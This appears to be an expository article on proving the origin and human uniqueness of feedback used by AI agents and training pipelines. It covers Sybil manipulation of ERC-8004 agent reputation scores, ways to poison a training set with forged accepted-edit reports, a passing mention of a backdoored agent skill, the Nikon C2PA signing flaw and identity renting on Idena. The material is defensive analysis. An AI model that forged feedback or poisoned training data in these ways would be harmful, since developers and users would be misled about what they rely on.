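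The standard has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to contact it. The reputation registry stores feedback as a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime". Anyone can submit feedback on an agent except its owner or an operator the owner has authorised. The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a task to see whether the result was correct. The team found no working validation registry on the main networks, so the study covers only identity and reputation.

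The team collected all identity and reputation records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

An agent searching these registries would find few usable entries. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. Many agents had ratings anyway. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file at all, so it is unclear what their reviewers had used.

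### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions an agent's average score must meet to be trustworthy, and found that the reputation registry met none of them.

Averaging ratings only makes sense if they measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 leaves the choice of scale to reviewers, and even ratings with the same label can use different ones. Some reviewers on Ethereum appear to have scored agents out of 5 under the label "review", and others out of 100. A 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 express the same opinion, but their average is 42. Other reviewers used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

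A few false records also mustn't be able to move the score very far. The registry's built-in summary is a simple average, and a rating can be any number up to 10<sup>38</sup>, positive or negative. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a forger can move the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

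Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this, but a forger could still raise a score by adding perfect ratings. To reach *t*, he would need

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

of them, rounded up. For an agent with two ratings averaging 85, one perfect rating is enough to reach 90. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one more to reach 90. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer. Replacing the average with the median would stop one extreme rating from deciding the result. It would do little for an agent with two honest ratings, because three false ones would outvote them.

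The third condition is that each record reflects a real interaction. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain included no reference to a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there commonly use. This doesn't prove that the other reviews are false, since an honest reviewer might have used a free service or paid from another account. But an agent consulting the score has almost no evidence it can use to check whether the reviews are real.

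Finally, manipulating a score should cost more than the forger can gain from it. Faking is profitable when *n* × *c* < *G*, so meeting this requirement depends on the price of a false record.

The standard's designers can fairly object that they never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. They warn in the specification that an unfiltered average is open to Sybil attacks, and they expect other services to choose credible reviewers and calculate better scores. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the expected system for rating reviewers doesn't exist yet and that any such system would have to start from the same unreliable feedback.

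### The price of 100 false reviews

Xiong and colleagues report that the median network fee for adding one feedback record is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. They also present these fees as the cost of manipulating a typical agent's score, because one record is usually enough to push it past 90.

At those prices, 100 false reviews would cost $5.50 on Ethereum, $0.42 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.27 on Base. Making them appear to come from 100 different people would cost a little more, because the forger would have to fund 100 wallets, the accounts that hold money on a blockchain. The forger wouldn't need to buy accounts or verify phone numbers.

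To estimate what a forger might gain, the team looked at payments to agents on Base. Among agents with traceable payments, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, or 259 times the cost of one false record. A forger gains only the extra business that a false rating brings in, not the full $0.70, but on Base about a quarter of a cent in extra business would cover the fee.

The study doesn't show that any agent chose badly because of a manipulated score, so the actual losses are unknown.

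### How the study identified Sybils

An owner can get around the ban on rating his own agent by opening another wallet. But the new wallet is empty, so someone must first send it some of the blockchain's currency to pay the fee for leaving feedback, and the public ledger shows who sent it.

Xiong and colleagues traced these first payments to their source and grouped reviewers whose money came from the same place, including across blockchains. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybils, then recalculated each agent's score without them.

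| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

If the flags are right, most of the reputations on BNB Smart Chain and Base rest on no independent opinion at all.

A shared source of money is weak evidence of a connection, however, because a cryptocurrency exchange or a company that sets up wallets for its users can make the first payment to thousands of unrelated customers. The team excluded smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as sources of funding, but they don't describe a similar exclusion for exchanges. They also give no error rate for the flags, so the true percentages could be much lower.

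The method can also miss Sybils. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more. The funding rule misses this clear case because it ignores money from smart contracts.

The reviewers' behaviour supports some of the flags. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 feedback records, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, which, together with the shared funding, makes it very unlikely that they were independent customers.

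They may not have been trying to promote anyone, though. For agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records raised scores by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Someone running automatic checks on thousands of agents from several wallets could produce similar records. The results might be useful, as long as readers counted them as one opinion.

The flagged feedback on Ethereum looks more like deliberate promotion. Removing it lowered the median score by 11 points. The feedback also affected 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a listed service, compared with 26.4% of rated agents overall. An agent looking to hire another would probably choose from the first group.

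### Why proof of payment did not help

ERC-8004 lets reviewers include a payment reference with their feedback, but the reviewer writes the file that contains it and the registry doesn't check it, so an agent that wants to trust only reviewers who paid can't rely on the reference alone. On Base, 770 feedback records included a payment reference. The study flagged 92.6% of them as coming from Sybils, the same share as among records with no evidence of any interaction.

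Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being able to enter anything as proof, but their data suggest that this isn't the main reason. They report that 669 records on Base contained a payment code that matched a real transfer. Only 57 of the 770 records escaped the Sybil flag, so at least 612 flagged records referred to real payments.

Real payments could still come from Sybils, since a forger can pay an agent he controls and get most of the money back. Or the flags may be wrong, because a platform may have funded the wallets of many genuine customers. All but one of the 669 payments went to a single account, which one platform uses to hold customers' money until a job is finished. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

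The shared account also hides which agent a reviewer hired, because customers' money passes through it before reaching anyone. Xiong and colleagues argue that the registry should verify that the reviewer paid the rated agent's own registered wallet before leaving feedback. This would stop people from inventing payments or citing unrelated ones, but a forger could still pass the check by paying his own agent.

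## Proving where a record came from

Suppose an AI assistant in a code editor suggests a bug fix. When a programmer accepts it, the editor reports this to the company that runs the assistant, and the report later becomes one of a million examples in a training set. Someone who wanted to poison the set could invent such a report, alter a real one on its way to the company, or send the same one a thousand times.

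Digital signatures can make all of this harder. The table lists the signatures the record could receive between the programmer's laptop and the training set.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor reports the accepted edit | The laptop, with a key in its security chip | An unmodified copy of the editor on a genuine laptop sent this report | Whether a person pressed the key, and whether they had read the edit |
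| The editor saves the file | The editor's maker | The file and its stated history are the same as when the editor signed them | Whether the stated history is true |
| The company turns reports into training examples | The server's processor | Which program produced the examples | Whether the reports were true |
| The company sells the training set | The company | The company released these examples | What it left out, and whether the examples are worth learning from |

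A company that runs the assistant can check its own logs for what the assistant suggested, so the company mainly needs the first signature. The other signatures matter more to someone without those logs, such as another AI developer that buys the data.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of bits, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has a file's hash can use it to check whether a copy has been changed.

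A hash doesn't show who made a file, because a forger can alter the file and hash the new version. Digital signatures solve this with a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key.

One widely used method, Ed25519, starts from a public point *B* on a curve. Anyone can multiply *B* by a whole number, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the number. The private key is a number *a*, and the public key is *A* = *aB*. To sign a message *M*, the signer takes a new secret number *r* and calculates

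*R* = *rB*

*h* = hash(*R*, *A*, *M*)

*s* = *r* + *ha*

The signature is *R* and *s* together. To check it, a reader recalculates *h* and tests whether

*sB* = *R* + *hA*

The two sides match because *sB* = *rB* + *haB*. If someone changes the message, *h* changes and the two sides no longer match. Finding a new *s* that makes them match would require the private key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. Readers rely on a certificate to find out whose key it is. A certificate is a third party's signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device.

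### Signing on the programmer's laptop

The company first needs to know that a report came from its own editor. Apple's *App Attest로 앱 보호하기*, a 2026 training session for app developers, warns that modified copies of an app can send valid-looking requests, such as falsified quiz submissions. A false report of an accepted edit is a similar threat. Apple's defence, App Attest, now works on Macs running macOS 27 as well as on phones, which makes it more useful for checking records of programming.

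Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* sets out the procedure. Applied to the editor, it works like this:

1. The editor has the laptop's security chip create a pair of keys. The private key stays in the chip.
2. The company's server sends the editor a challenge, which is a random value that it will accept only once.
3. App Attest provides a certificate that links the new public key to the challenge and the editor's identity. The server checks that the certificate traces back to Apple and stores the public key.
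4. When the programmer accepts an edit, the editor gets a new challenge and puts it in the report. App Attest signs the report, together with a counter that goes up each time.
5. The server checks the signature and the challenge, and makes sure that the counter is higher than last time.

The server rejects a genuine report that a forger resends, because it has already used that challenge, and a report altered in transit, because the signature no longer matches. For a report from a Mac, the server must also check a value showing that the Mac's built-in system protections are on.

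Google has a similar service for Android. According to its *Overview of the Play Integrity API*, developers can use the service to check whether a user got the app through Google Play, whether the app is unmodified and whether the device is genuine. They can also check whether the device has recent security updates.

A company that uses these services has to trust Apple or Google and the security of the devices. Each check needs little computing, but the platform may limit how many an app can request. In guidance from 2024, Google set a default limit of 10,000 requests a day across all copies of an app, although developers can ask for more. If an app requested a check on every accepted edit, a thousand people who each accepted 50 edits a day would generate 50,000 requests, five times the default.

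### Automation on a genuine device

A script, or an AI agent that controls the keyboard, can press the accept key in a genuine editor on a genuine laptop. App Attest would then sign an accurate report that the editor had registered an accepted edit, even though no person made the decision.

A forger might also break into one device and use it to sign reports for many altered copies of the app. To help developers spot this, Apple estimates how many separate keys App Attest has certified for the app on each device over 30 days. An unusually high number suggests the device is serving other copies, but Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* says nobody can detect fraud with certainty. Google advises developers not to use its verdicts as their only defence against abuse.

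Attestation still makes false records more expensive, because the forger needs real devices. Suppose a marketplace allows one account per phone and a used phone costs $50. Fifty accounts would then require $2,500 worth of phones, plus $13 for verification codes at the average US price. But a business that reused the phones for a hundred customers would spend only $25 per customer on them. Attestation is therefore more likely to deter a seller who fakes their own reviews than a business that regularly fakes reviews for others.

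### Attaching a history to a file

App Attest helps a server check a report when it arrives. A file can also carry a signed history that others can check years later. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, and is best known for its use on photos and video. Version 2.3, from December 2025, added support for plain text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* includes a method from version 2.4 that stores the history, or a link to it, in a source code comment. Encypher sells services based on the standard.

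To record the accepted edit, the editor would do the following:

1. It writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. One might say that an AI assistant changed lines 40 to 52, and another contains a hash of the file.
2. It lists the assertions in a document called a claim and signs the claim with its maker's private key.
3. It can ask a separate time-stamping authority to sign the claim too, which fixes the date.
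4. It packs all this into a manifest and attaches it to the file. A manifest can refer to earlier ones, so the history can cover several edits.

A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate authority on a list of trusted ones. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it has the right form, nobody has altered it since signing, and the signer's certificate was in date and not revoked. It calls the manifest "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the list. A valid or trusted manifest can still contain false assertions. The standard leaves readers to judge whether the assertions are true, and they may consider who signed the manifest.

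C2PA also separates assertions the signer made from those it gathered elsewhere. If a plugin reported that a person had written line 60, the editor could include this in the manifest as a gathered assertion. The editor's signature would show that the statement was in the manifest, but the editor might have no way of checking whether it was true.

The reader has to trust the signer, the certificate authority, any time-stamping authority and the checking software. Signing takes little computing, so more of the effort probably goes into protecting keys and keeping manifests attached and up to date. If another program changes the code's spacing, the file's hash changes and someone has to sign a new manifest. Anyone can also delete the manifest, and as long as most code has none, a missing manifest is little reason to suspect a file.

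### The camera that signed an AI image

Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. It included a service that let the camera sign photos using C2PA, to make images more credible. By 4 September, Nikon had confirmed a flaw in the service.

The photographer Adam Horshack found the flaw using two Z6III cameras, only one of which had a C2PA certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how he took a picture with the uncertified camera and moved its memory card to the certified one. He then used a mode that combines two exposures into one image, with the uncertified picture as the first exposure and a black picture, taken with the lens cap on, as the second. The certified camera signed the result, which passed an online verification tool.

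Horshack later did the same with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a passenger jet. According to his account in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, he wrote software to convert the picture into Nikon's raw image format. The camera therefore signed a digital copy of the AI image, not a photo of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers could no longer use the signatures on their pictures as proof of provenance. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that cameras with a certificate could keep signing new images until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service. The available verification tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default, so they continued to accept the pug image.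 Horshack's images failed verification when he forced the tools to check, and he asked the developers of one tool to make the check the default.

### False inputs and stolen keys

The camera signed image data from a memory card as if it had captured the scene itself. Horshack didn't steal the camera's private key or break the signature method.

A camera without this flaw can still sign a misleading picture if someone points it at a screen. The photo is genuine, but a viewer may not realise it shows a screen. An editor that logs key presses has the same weakness, since it can record a press correctly without detecting what caused it. A sensor can also be wrong without any forgery. The list of data failures in Schneier on Security includes the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control system acted on faulty sensor readings. Signatures could have shown which sensor sent the readings, but the readings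 would still have been wrong.

A stolen key is worse in one way, because the thief can sign anything without using the device. The usual response is to revoke the certificate, and a trusted time-stamp can limit the damage. If a thief stole a key on 1 June, readers can still accept a signature that a time-stamping authority dated in May. Without the time-stamp, the thief could put any date on a forgery. Time-stamps would not have preserved trust in the genuine Nikon photos, because the flaw had existed from the start, so an early date was no evidence that a photo was real.

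### Showing what happened on the server

Once the report reaches the company, software might remove duplicates and personal details before turning it into a training example. A buyer of the data can't see this happen. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without the server's owner being able to read or alter its memory. It can provide evidence of what the software did:

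1. The owner loads the program, and the processor calculates its hash.
2. The program creates a pair of keys inside the protected area.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the program's hash and new public key. It does this with a key certified by the processor's manufacturer.
4. The buyer compares the hash with that of a program they have inspected.
5. The program processes the reports, then uses its own private key to sign the resulting examples and a hash of the reports it received.

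The buyer gets evidence that a known program produced these examples from those reports. They have to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever inspected the program. The company needs suitable processors and may lose some speed, but inspecting the program properly could be a bigger burden than either.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. The company can also choose which reports to feed the program, and false reports will still produce false examples. The processor's key can leak too. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the keys that Intel processors used to sign these statements. A forger with such a key could sign a statement for a program that never ran.

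The company can also commit itself to a particular training set. It hashes every example, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. To prove that one accepted edit is in a set of a million examples, it needs to show only 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. This doesn't prove that the company trained its model on the set, or that it used nothing else.

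### Proving what a website showed

Evidence about an edit may be on another company's website. Suppose the programmer wants to sell the record to an AI developer and prove that the project's owners adopted the fix. The proof is on a GitHub page that only members can see, and a screenshot of it would be easy to fake.

A recording of the browser's encrypted session with GitHub doesn't prove where the record came from either. The encryption protocol, TLS, gives the browser and the website shared secret keys. The website uses these to attach a check code to each message, which lets the browser detect tampering. But the programmer could use the browser's copy of the keys to give a false page a correct code.

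DECO and TLSNotary solve this by keeping part of the key from the user until it is too late to cheat. In simplified form:

1. A verifier joins the session. The user holds one share of the key and the verifier holds the other. If the key were 1101, the user might have 1011 and the verifier 0110. Putting a 1 wherever the shares differ gives the key, but neither share reveals it alone.
2. Together they carry out the calculations that a browser would normally do, without showing each other their shares.
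3. The user receives the encrypted page and sends the verifier a commitment to it, such as a hash.
4. The verifier releases its share. The user can now check the page, but a changed page would no longer match the commitment.
5. The user reveals only the line about the fix, or gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the page is true without revealing the page.

The verifier can then sign a statement that GitHub served a page containing that line, and GitHub doesn't have to do anything. Other methods in this family, known as zkTLS, send the encrypted session through the verifier's server and have the user prove later what it contained. This requires less joint calculation, but the verifier has to be sure it was really connected to the website.

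The AI developer must trust the website and the verifier. If the verifier worked with a dishonest user, they would have both shares of the key and could forge any page. The user also has to run the joint calculation during the visit, which makes the visit slower, especially for large pages.

A zkTLS proof shows what the site displayed, whether or not it was true. When O'Reilly pushed his backdoored skill's download count past 4,000, anyone could have made a valid proof that ClawHub displayed that number.

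### Claims and receipts

A reviewer can write "I bought this kettle" and add an order number, but neither proves the purchase. The payment references in ERC-8004 feedback are the same kind of claim.

A signed receipt adds the seller's confirmation that a sale took place. At purchase, the seller signs a message identifying the product, the order number and a public key supplied by the buyer. The buyer later attaches this receipt to the review and signs both with the matching private key. A reader can then check that the seller confirmed the sale and that the same buyer wrote the review. Someone also has to keep a list of used receipts, or one purchase could support any number of reviews.

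Requiring each review to come with a receipt signed by the seller works well against a rival who wants to post fifty bad reviews, since he would have to buy fifty kettles. It does little to stop a seller from praising his own kettle, because he can sign as many false receipts as he likes. Sellers should also have to issue the receipt at the time of sale, before they know whether the customer is happy.

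A receipt from the marketplace is better evidence, particularly if the marketplace charges for each sale. The seller of the leaky kettle expected to spend $25 on fifty fake reviews and come out $175 ahead. If each review must come with a receipt for a $30 sale and the marketplace keeps 10%, he pays another $150 in commission, which cuts his gain to $25 before any postage.

Accepted edits can have receipts as well. The assistant's server could sign each suggestion it sends, so that nobody could report accepting a suggestion it never made. A testing service could sign a statement that the edited program passed its tests, which would give an AI developer evidence of the edit's quality beyond the fact that the programmer pressed a key to accept it.

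### Work done partly with AI

An accepted edit is a record of human behaviour, but an AI model wrote the code. The programmer may have studied it for ten minutes, changed two lines or accepted it unread.

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, propose judging work made partly by AI by asking whether a person's judgment, attention or responsibility is an essential part of what the buyer is paying for. They are writing about markets for human work, but the test also suits training data. An AI developer who uses accepted edits as feedback wants the programmer's judgment of the code, so it doesn't matter that a model wrote the code. The record loses its value if an AI agent, rather than the programmer, decided to accept the edit.

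A C2PA manifest can list the tools that changed a file, but it can't show how carefully anyone read the changes. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person can sign chosen parts of a manifest separately from the software that made it. The programmer could use this to vouch for a statement that they had reviewed lines 40 to 52. They would then be answerable for the review, although they might still have skipped it.

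People may also have a reason to understate how much AI they used. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction research in which even minimal AI involvement sharply lowered how much people valued artworks. If AI developers paid more for unaided human work, sellers would have a similar reason to hide AI help. Timing data could expose some careless claims, for example by showing that someone accepted a 200-line edit in a third of a second, but collecting it means watching people more closely.

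### What traceable records reveal

If the same device key signs every report, anyone with the reports can link them. A year of accepted edits could show when a programmer worked, which projects they worked on and which mistakes they kept making. Under Apple's instructions, the server stores each public key with the user it belongs to.

Accurate data can still do harm in the wrong setting. The essay in Schneier on Security uses the term "contextual integrity" for keeping data within the uses people expect. Programmers who let an assistant learn from their edits probably don't expect their employer to rank them using those records.

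Replacing a name or phone number with its hash offers little protection. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

The company could delete the signatures and keys after checking them, but then a later buyer would have nothing to check. A program in a TEE could instead check the signatures, remove them and sign a statement that every record had passed. The buyer would not see the programmers' keys, but would have to trust the program and the processor.

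C2PA lets people remove some assertions, such as a photo's location, when they reuse a file in new work. The new manifest records that something was removed. People can't remove the list of edits or the hash of the content this way. The standard also no longer includes a feature that identified people in the information attached to assertions.

Device attestation doesn't have to collect more data about the user. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* says that relying on security hardware cut the device information needed for its default verdict by about 90%.

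### What is in use

Apple and Google now offer device attestation to app developers. Mozilla has included Apple's service, App Attest, in its code for Firefox on iPhones, for the stated purpose of controlling access to its language-model service. This protects the language-model service from unauthorised apps but does not verify training data.

Some software comes with a signed history too. Encypher's library has a statement that gives the package's hash, the exact version of the source code and the automated process that built it. An AI agent could check this statement before installing the library, which would catch a substituted package but not malicious code in the original source.

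Cloud companies rent out servers with TEEs, and working zkTLS software exists. But there is little public evidence that AI developers use any of the four methods to verify the votes, ratings or accepted edits they train on. Some may use device attestation to keep scripts out of their apps, which would also protect the feedback those apps collect. Buying signed edits from programmers, with receipts from testing services, is still only an idea.

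*Proof of Humanity* (Barros, 2025) suggests that phone companies certify content as human, partly by linking it to a subscriber's SIM card. The paper does not build or test the idea. A SIM card identifies a subscription, not the person typing, and the farms that sell verification codes already run thousands of SIM cards.

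## Limiting each person to one identity

One person with a hundred laptops can send a hundred accepted edits, all with valid signatures. To avoid counting that person as a hundred people, the company collecting the edits has to know how many people are behind its accounts, but not who they are.

### Why strangers can't easily prove they are different people

In 2002 the Microsoft researcher John Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that telling strangers apart is practically impossible in a large network unless a trusted authority vouches for them. In his model, a computer knows others only by their messages, so one sender can use any number of names. The computer can test for this by setting a task too big for one sender, such as asking every name to solve a different hard puzzle within a minute.

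Requiring each member to solve a computational puzzle works badly when some members have much faster machines than others. If an attacker's machine is 500 times as fast as the weakest one the network has to admit, the attacker can pass as 500 members. Harder puzzles don't help, because they shut out the weakest honest members first. All identities also have to be tested at the same time. Otherwise even a slow machine can claim any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

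Letting members vouch for newcomers has similar problems. If a network admits anyone ten members vouch for, an attacker who gets ten names in can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. An attacker with only one ordinary computer can also get several names admitted if members run their tests at different times. He passes the tests of ten honest members under one name, then those of ten more under another. In a network of 1,000 honest members, he ends up with 100 names, each vouched for by ten honest members.

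Douceur concluded that a network without an authority could limit each person to one identity only if its members had nearly equal resources, tests ran simultaneously across the whole network, and more members vouched for each newcomer than there were dishonest members. He thought no large network could meet these conditions.

He was writing about computers. People come closer to meeting his conditions, because nobody can be in two places at once or solve picture puzzles 500 times as fast as their neighbour. Some of the schemes below depend on these limits.

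*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification by an authority works only if the authority gives everyone exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no way to ensure this. The authority in a scheme can also be easy to overlook. For example, a site that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies as its authority, and they will sell one customer a thousand SIM cards.

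### Ways to make identities scarce

The simplest method is to charge for each account. At $4 an account, fifty fake kettle reviews would cost $200, which is all the extra profit the seller expected from them. But few honest customers would pay $4 to review a kettle. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues argue in *Personhood credentials* (2024) that fees are hardest on people with low incomes and still don't stop the most profitable fraud. A refundable deposit is easier on honest customers, but a forger who avoids detection also gets the money back.

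Social-graph methods use existing relationships. A newcomer gets in if enough trusted members vouch for them, and software may also look for suspicious patterns in who knows whom. Friends are better at judging whether someone exists than whether that person already has an account, because someone's colleagues and football team could each vouch for them under a different name. According to Adler and colleagues, these systems often start from a core of people verified by documents, biometrics or meetings, and so still need an authority.

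Another approach requires everyone to do something at the same moment. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores "pseudonym parties", where people gather in person at a set time. Organisers close the entrances and give everyone inside one token, without asking for names. Events in different towns can run at the same time so that nobody attends two. Getting people to turn up is difficult, and a dishonest organiser could keep a few hundred tokens.

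Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, propose an online version with short puzzles that every account has to keep solving. If one person can solve τ puzzles in the time allowed, then *m* people can keep at most

*m* × τ

accounts active. If τ is 20, five hired workers can run 100 accounts. The scheme therefore doesn't limit anyone to one identity, but it does make a forger pay for his false identities again in every period. It also assumes that AI can't solve the puzzles in time. Maleki and colleagues state this openly as an assumption and expect to need new kinds of puzzle as AI improves.

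Official documents build on identity checks that governments have already done. A passport's chip contains signed data that software can check, whereas a photo of a driving licence is easy to fake. But some people have two passports, and many have none.

Biometric checks compare part of a person's body, such as the iris, with records of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone has something to scan, but false matches become more likely as the system grows. If each comparison had a one-in-a-billion chance of confusing two people, a newcomer to a system with 18 million members would have a 1.8% chance of being wrongly rejected as a duplicate. The issuer could require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people would manage to enrol twice.

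### A personhood credential, step by step

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. The issuer gives each person at most one, and nobody can use it to link that person's activity on different services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. Here is how a customer might get a credential and use it to review a kettle:

1. Enrolment: she shows the issuer her passport or has her iris scanned.
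2. Duplicate check: the issuer compares the passport number or scan with those it has already accepted. It can record that a passport has been used without recording which credential its owner received.
3. Issue: her phone creates a private key and calculates a public value from it. The issuer adds this one value to a list of valid credentials.
4. Proof: when she posts a review, her phone gives the marketplace a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for some value on the list. The marketplace doesn't learn which value.
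5. Nullifier: her phone also sends a one-use code, called a nullifier, and proves that it calculated the code from the same private key. The marketplace stores the code and rejects any later review that comes with it.

In a simple version, the nullifier is

hash(*k*, *context*)

where *k* is her private key and the context is a public label such as "reviews of this kettle". Her phone will always produce the same code for this kettle, so a second review gives her away as a repeat reviewer, though not by name. A toaster has a different label and gives an unrelated code. Nobody can work backwards by trying every possible key, as they could with hashed phone numbers, because the key is a very long random number.

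The proof stays manageable even when the list is long. If the issuer combines the values into a single hash, about 25 hashes link any one of 18 million values to that hash. The phone proves that it holds such a chain of hashes without revealing the chain.

The choice of context sets the limit. "Reviews of this kettle" allows each person one review of that kettle, while "this shop, October" allows each person one review across the whole shop that month. To allow ten, the phone could include a number from 1 to 10 in the calculation, which gives each person exactly ten valid codes. The marketplace can enforce this limit, but it can't tell which codes came from the same person, so it can't see who has used all ten.

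Anyone who stole or borrowed the customer's private key could use her credential. Adler and colleagues therefore want credentials to expire, or issuers to check from time to time that the original person still holds them.

### World ID

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, from World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also heads OpenAI. People enrol by looking into an "orb", a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises. World says it has verified more than 18 million people in 160 countries, according to UC Today's *What If You Weren't Actually There?*

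Earlier versions worked much like the five steps above. According to Worldcoin, as the project was formerly called, the user's device created a private key, and a public value calculated from it went onto a blockchain. The underlying protocol, Semaphore, produced the nullifier by hashing a secret value with a public context.

The version of World ID released on 17 April 2026 lets people use several devices and replace lost keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. If a nullifier depended only on a replaceable key, anyone could get a new nullifier by changing keys. Coinlive reports that a group of servers now helps to generate nullifiers.

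*Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF* explains why a similar design splits its secret among a group of servers. A single server with the whole secret could try every known account until it found the one that matched a code. Splitting the secret prevents this unless enough of the servers collude, so users' privacy depends partly on who runs them.

Not every World ID is backed by an iris scan. L2BEAT's *Worldcoin Semaphore* describes two lists in the earlier system, one for people verified by an orb and one for unique phones. The new version adds a "Selfie Check" for less sensitive uses. A marketplace that accepted the phone list would allow one identity per phone, so a forger could buy fifty phones and get fifty identities.

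According to Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, World announced in October 2026 that Zoom, Bain Capital and VanEck Funds were adopting its technology. On Zoom, a blue badge indicates to others on the call that a participant is human and is who they claim to be. A personhood credential alone can't establish who someone is, because it is supposed to keep its holder's name secret. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the company's new banking tools combine credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera.

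These deals show that companies want the product, but they are little evidence that World ID keeps one person from holding several identities, since an investment firm that scans its own staff already knows who they are. World says that its system is open source and auditable. According to Unchained, it also says that the security company Least Authority has independently audited ProveKit, World's software for making zero-knowledge proofs. Such an audit can find errors in the proofs, but it can't show how often the orb enrols someone twice or how many people let others use their IDs. World wrote in its white paper that it expected determined attackers to fool or compromise some orbs, as Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) note in *Compressed to 0*, a study of another personhood system.

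### How people rented out their identities on Idena

Idena was a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give each person one vote and an equal share of the rewards. Users didn't have to provide documents or scans. Every one to three weeks, at the same fixed time worldwide, everyone who wanted to keep an account had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a series of photos that told a story in one order but made no sense in another.

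Idena's scheme worked by its own standard. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create accounts during the study period, and that hardly anyone could complete the puzzles for two accounts in time. Idena came close to Douceur's conditions by testing people of roughly equal ability at the same time.

Idena also discouraged account sales by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. Anyone with the private key could withdraw this money by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could do so right after the sale, which made buying an account risky.

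Renting avoided this problem. Operators paid people in local currency to solve the puzzles and kept the private keys themselves. Some gave participants a modified version of the software that hid the key. One operator told the Idena team that he had found more than 500 people, and another, in Indonesia, had over 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and received almost half the rewards. The top three controlled about 19% of accounts.

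Not all of these people were victims. Running an account took some effort, and some participants may have knowingly handed over their keys in return for help and a share of the proceeds. Blockchain records can't distinguish them from the victims. The effect on a vote count is similar in both cases, because one operator can cast hundreds of votes.

Two of the three authors owned Idena's currency, and one of those two was a founder. They had reason to play the problem down, which makes their report of it more credible. They add that account trading also affects several other personhood systems.

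Idena's rewards gave operators a reason to collect accounts. A credential that pays nothing would be less attractive to them, but anyone who profits from false reviews would still have a reason to collect several.

### The price of 100 false records

Idena gives a rough idea of what renting people for another purpose might cost. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that each session took about 15 minutes, including setup. Nobody published the operators' wage bills, so they assumed that participants earned at least the typical local wage, which they put at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. At those wages, a session would cost 18 cents in Indonesia and 55 cents in Russia.

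Someone who understood what the account earned would want more. The median reward was $14 a session, though rewards ranged from $1.60 to $98 as the currency's price changed.

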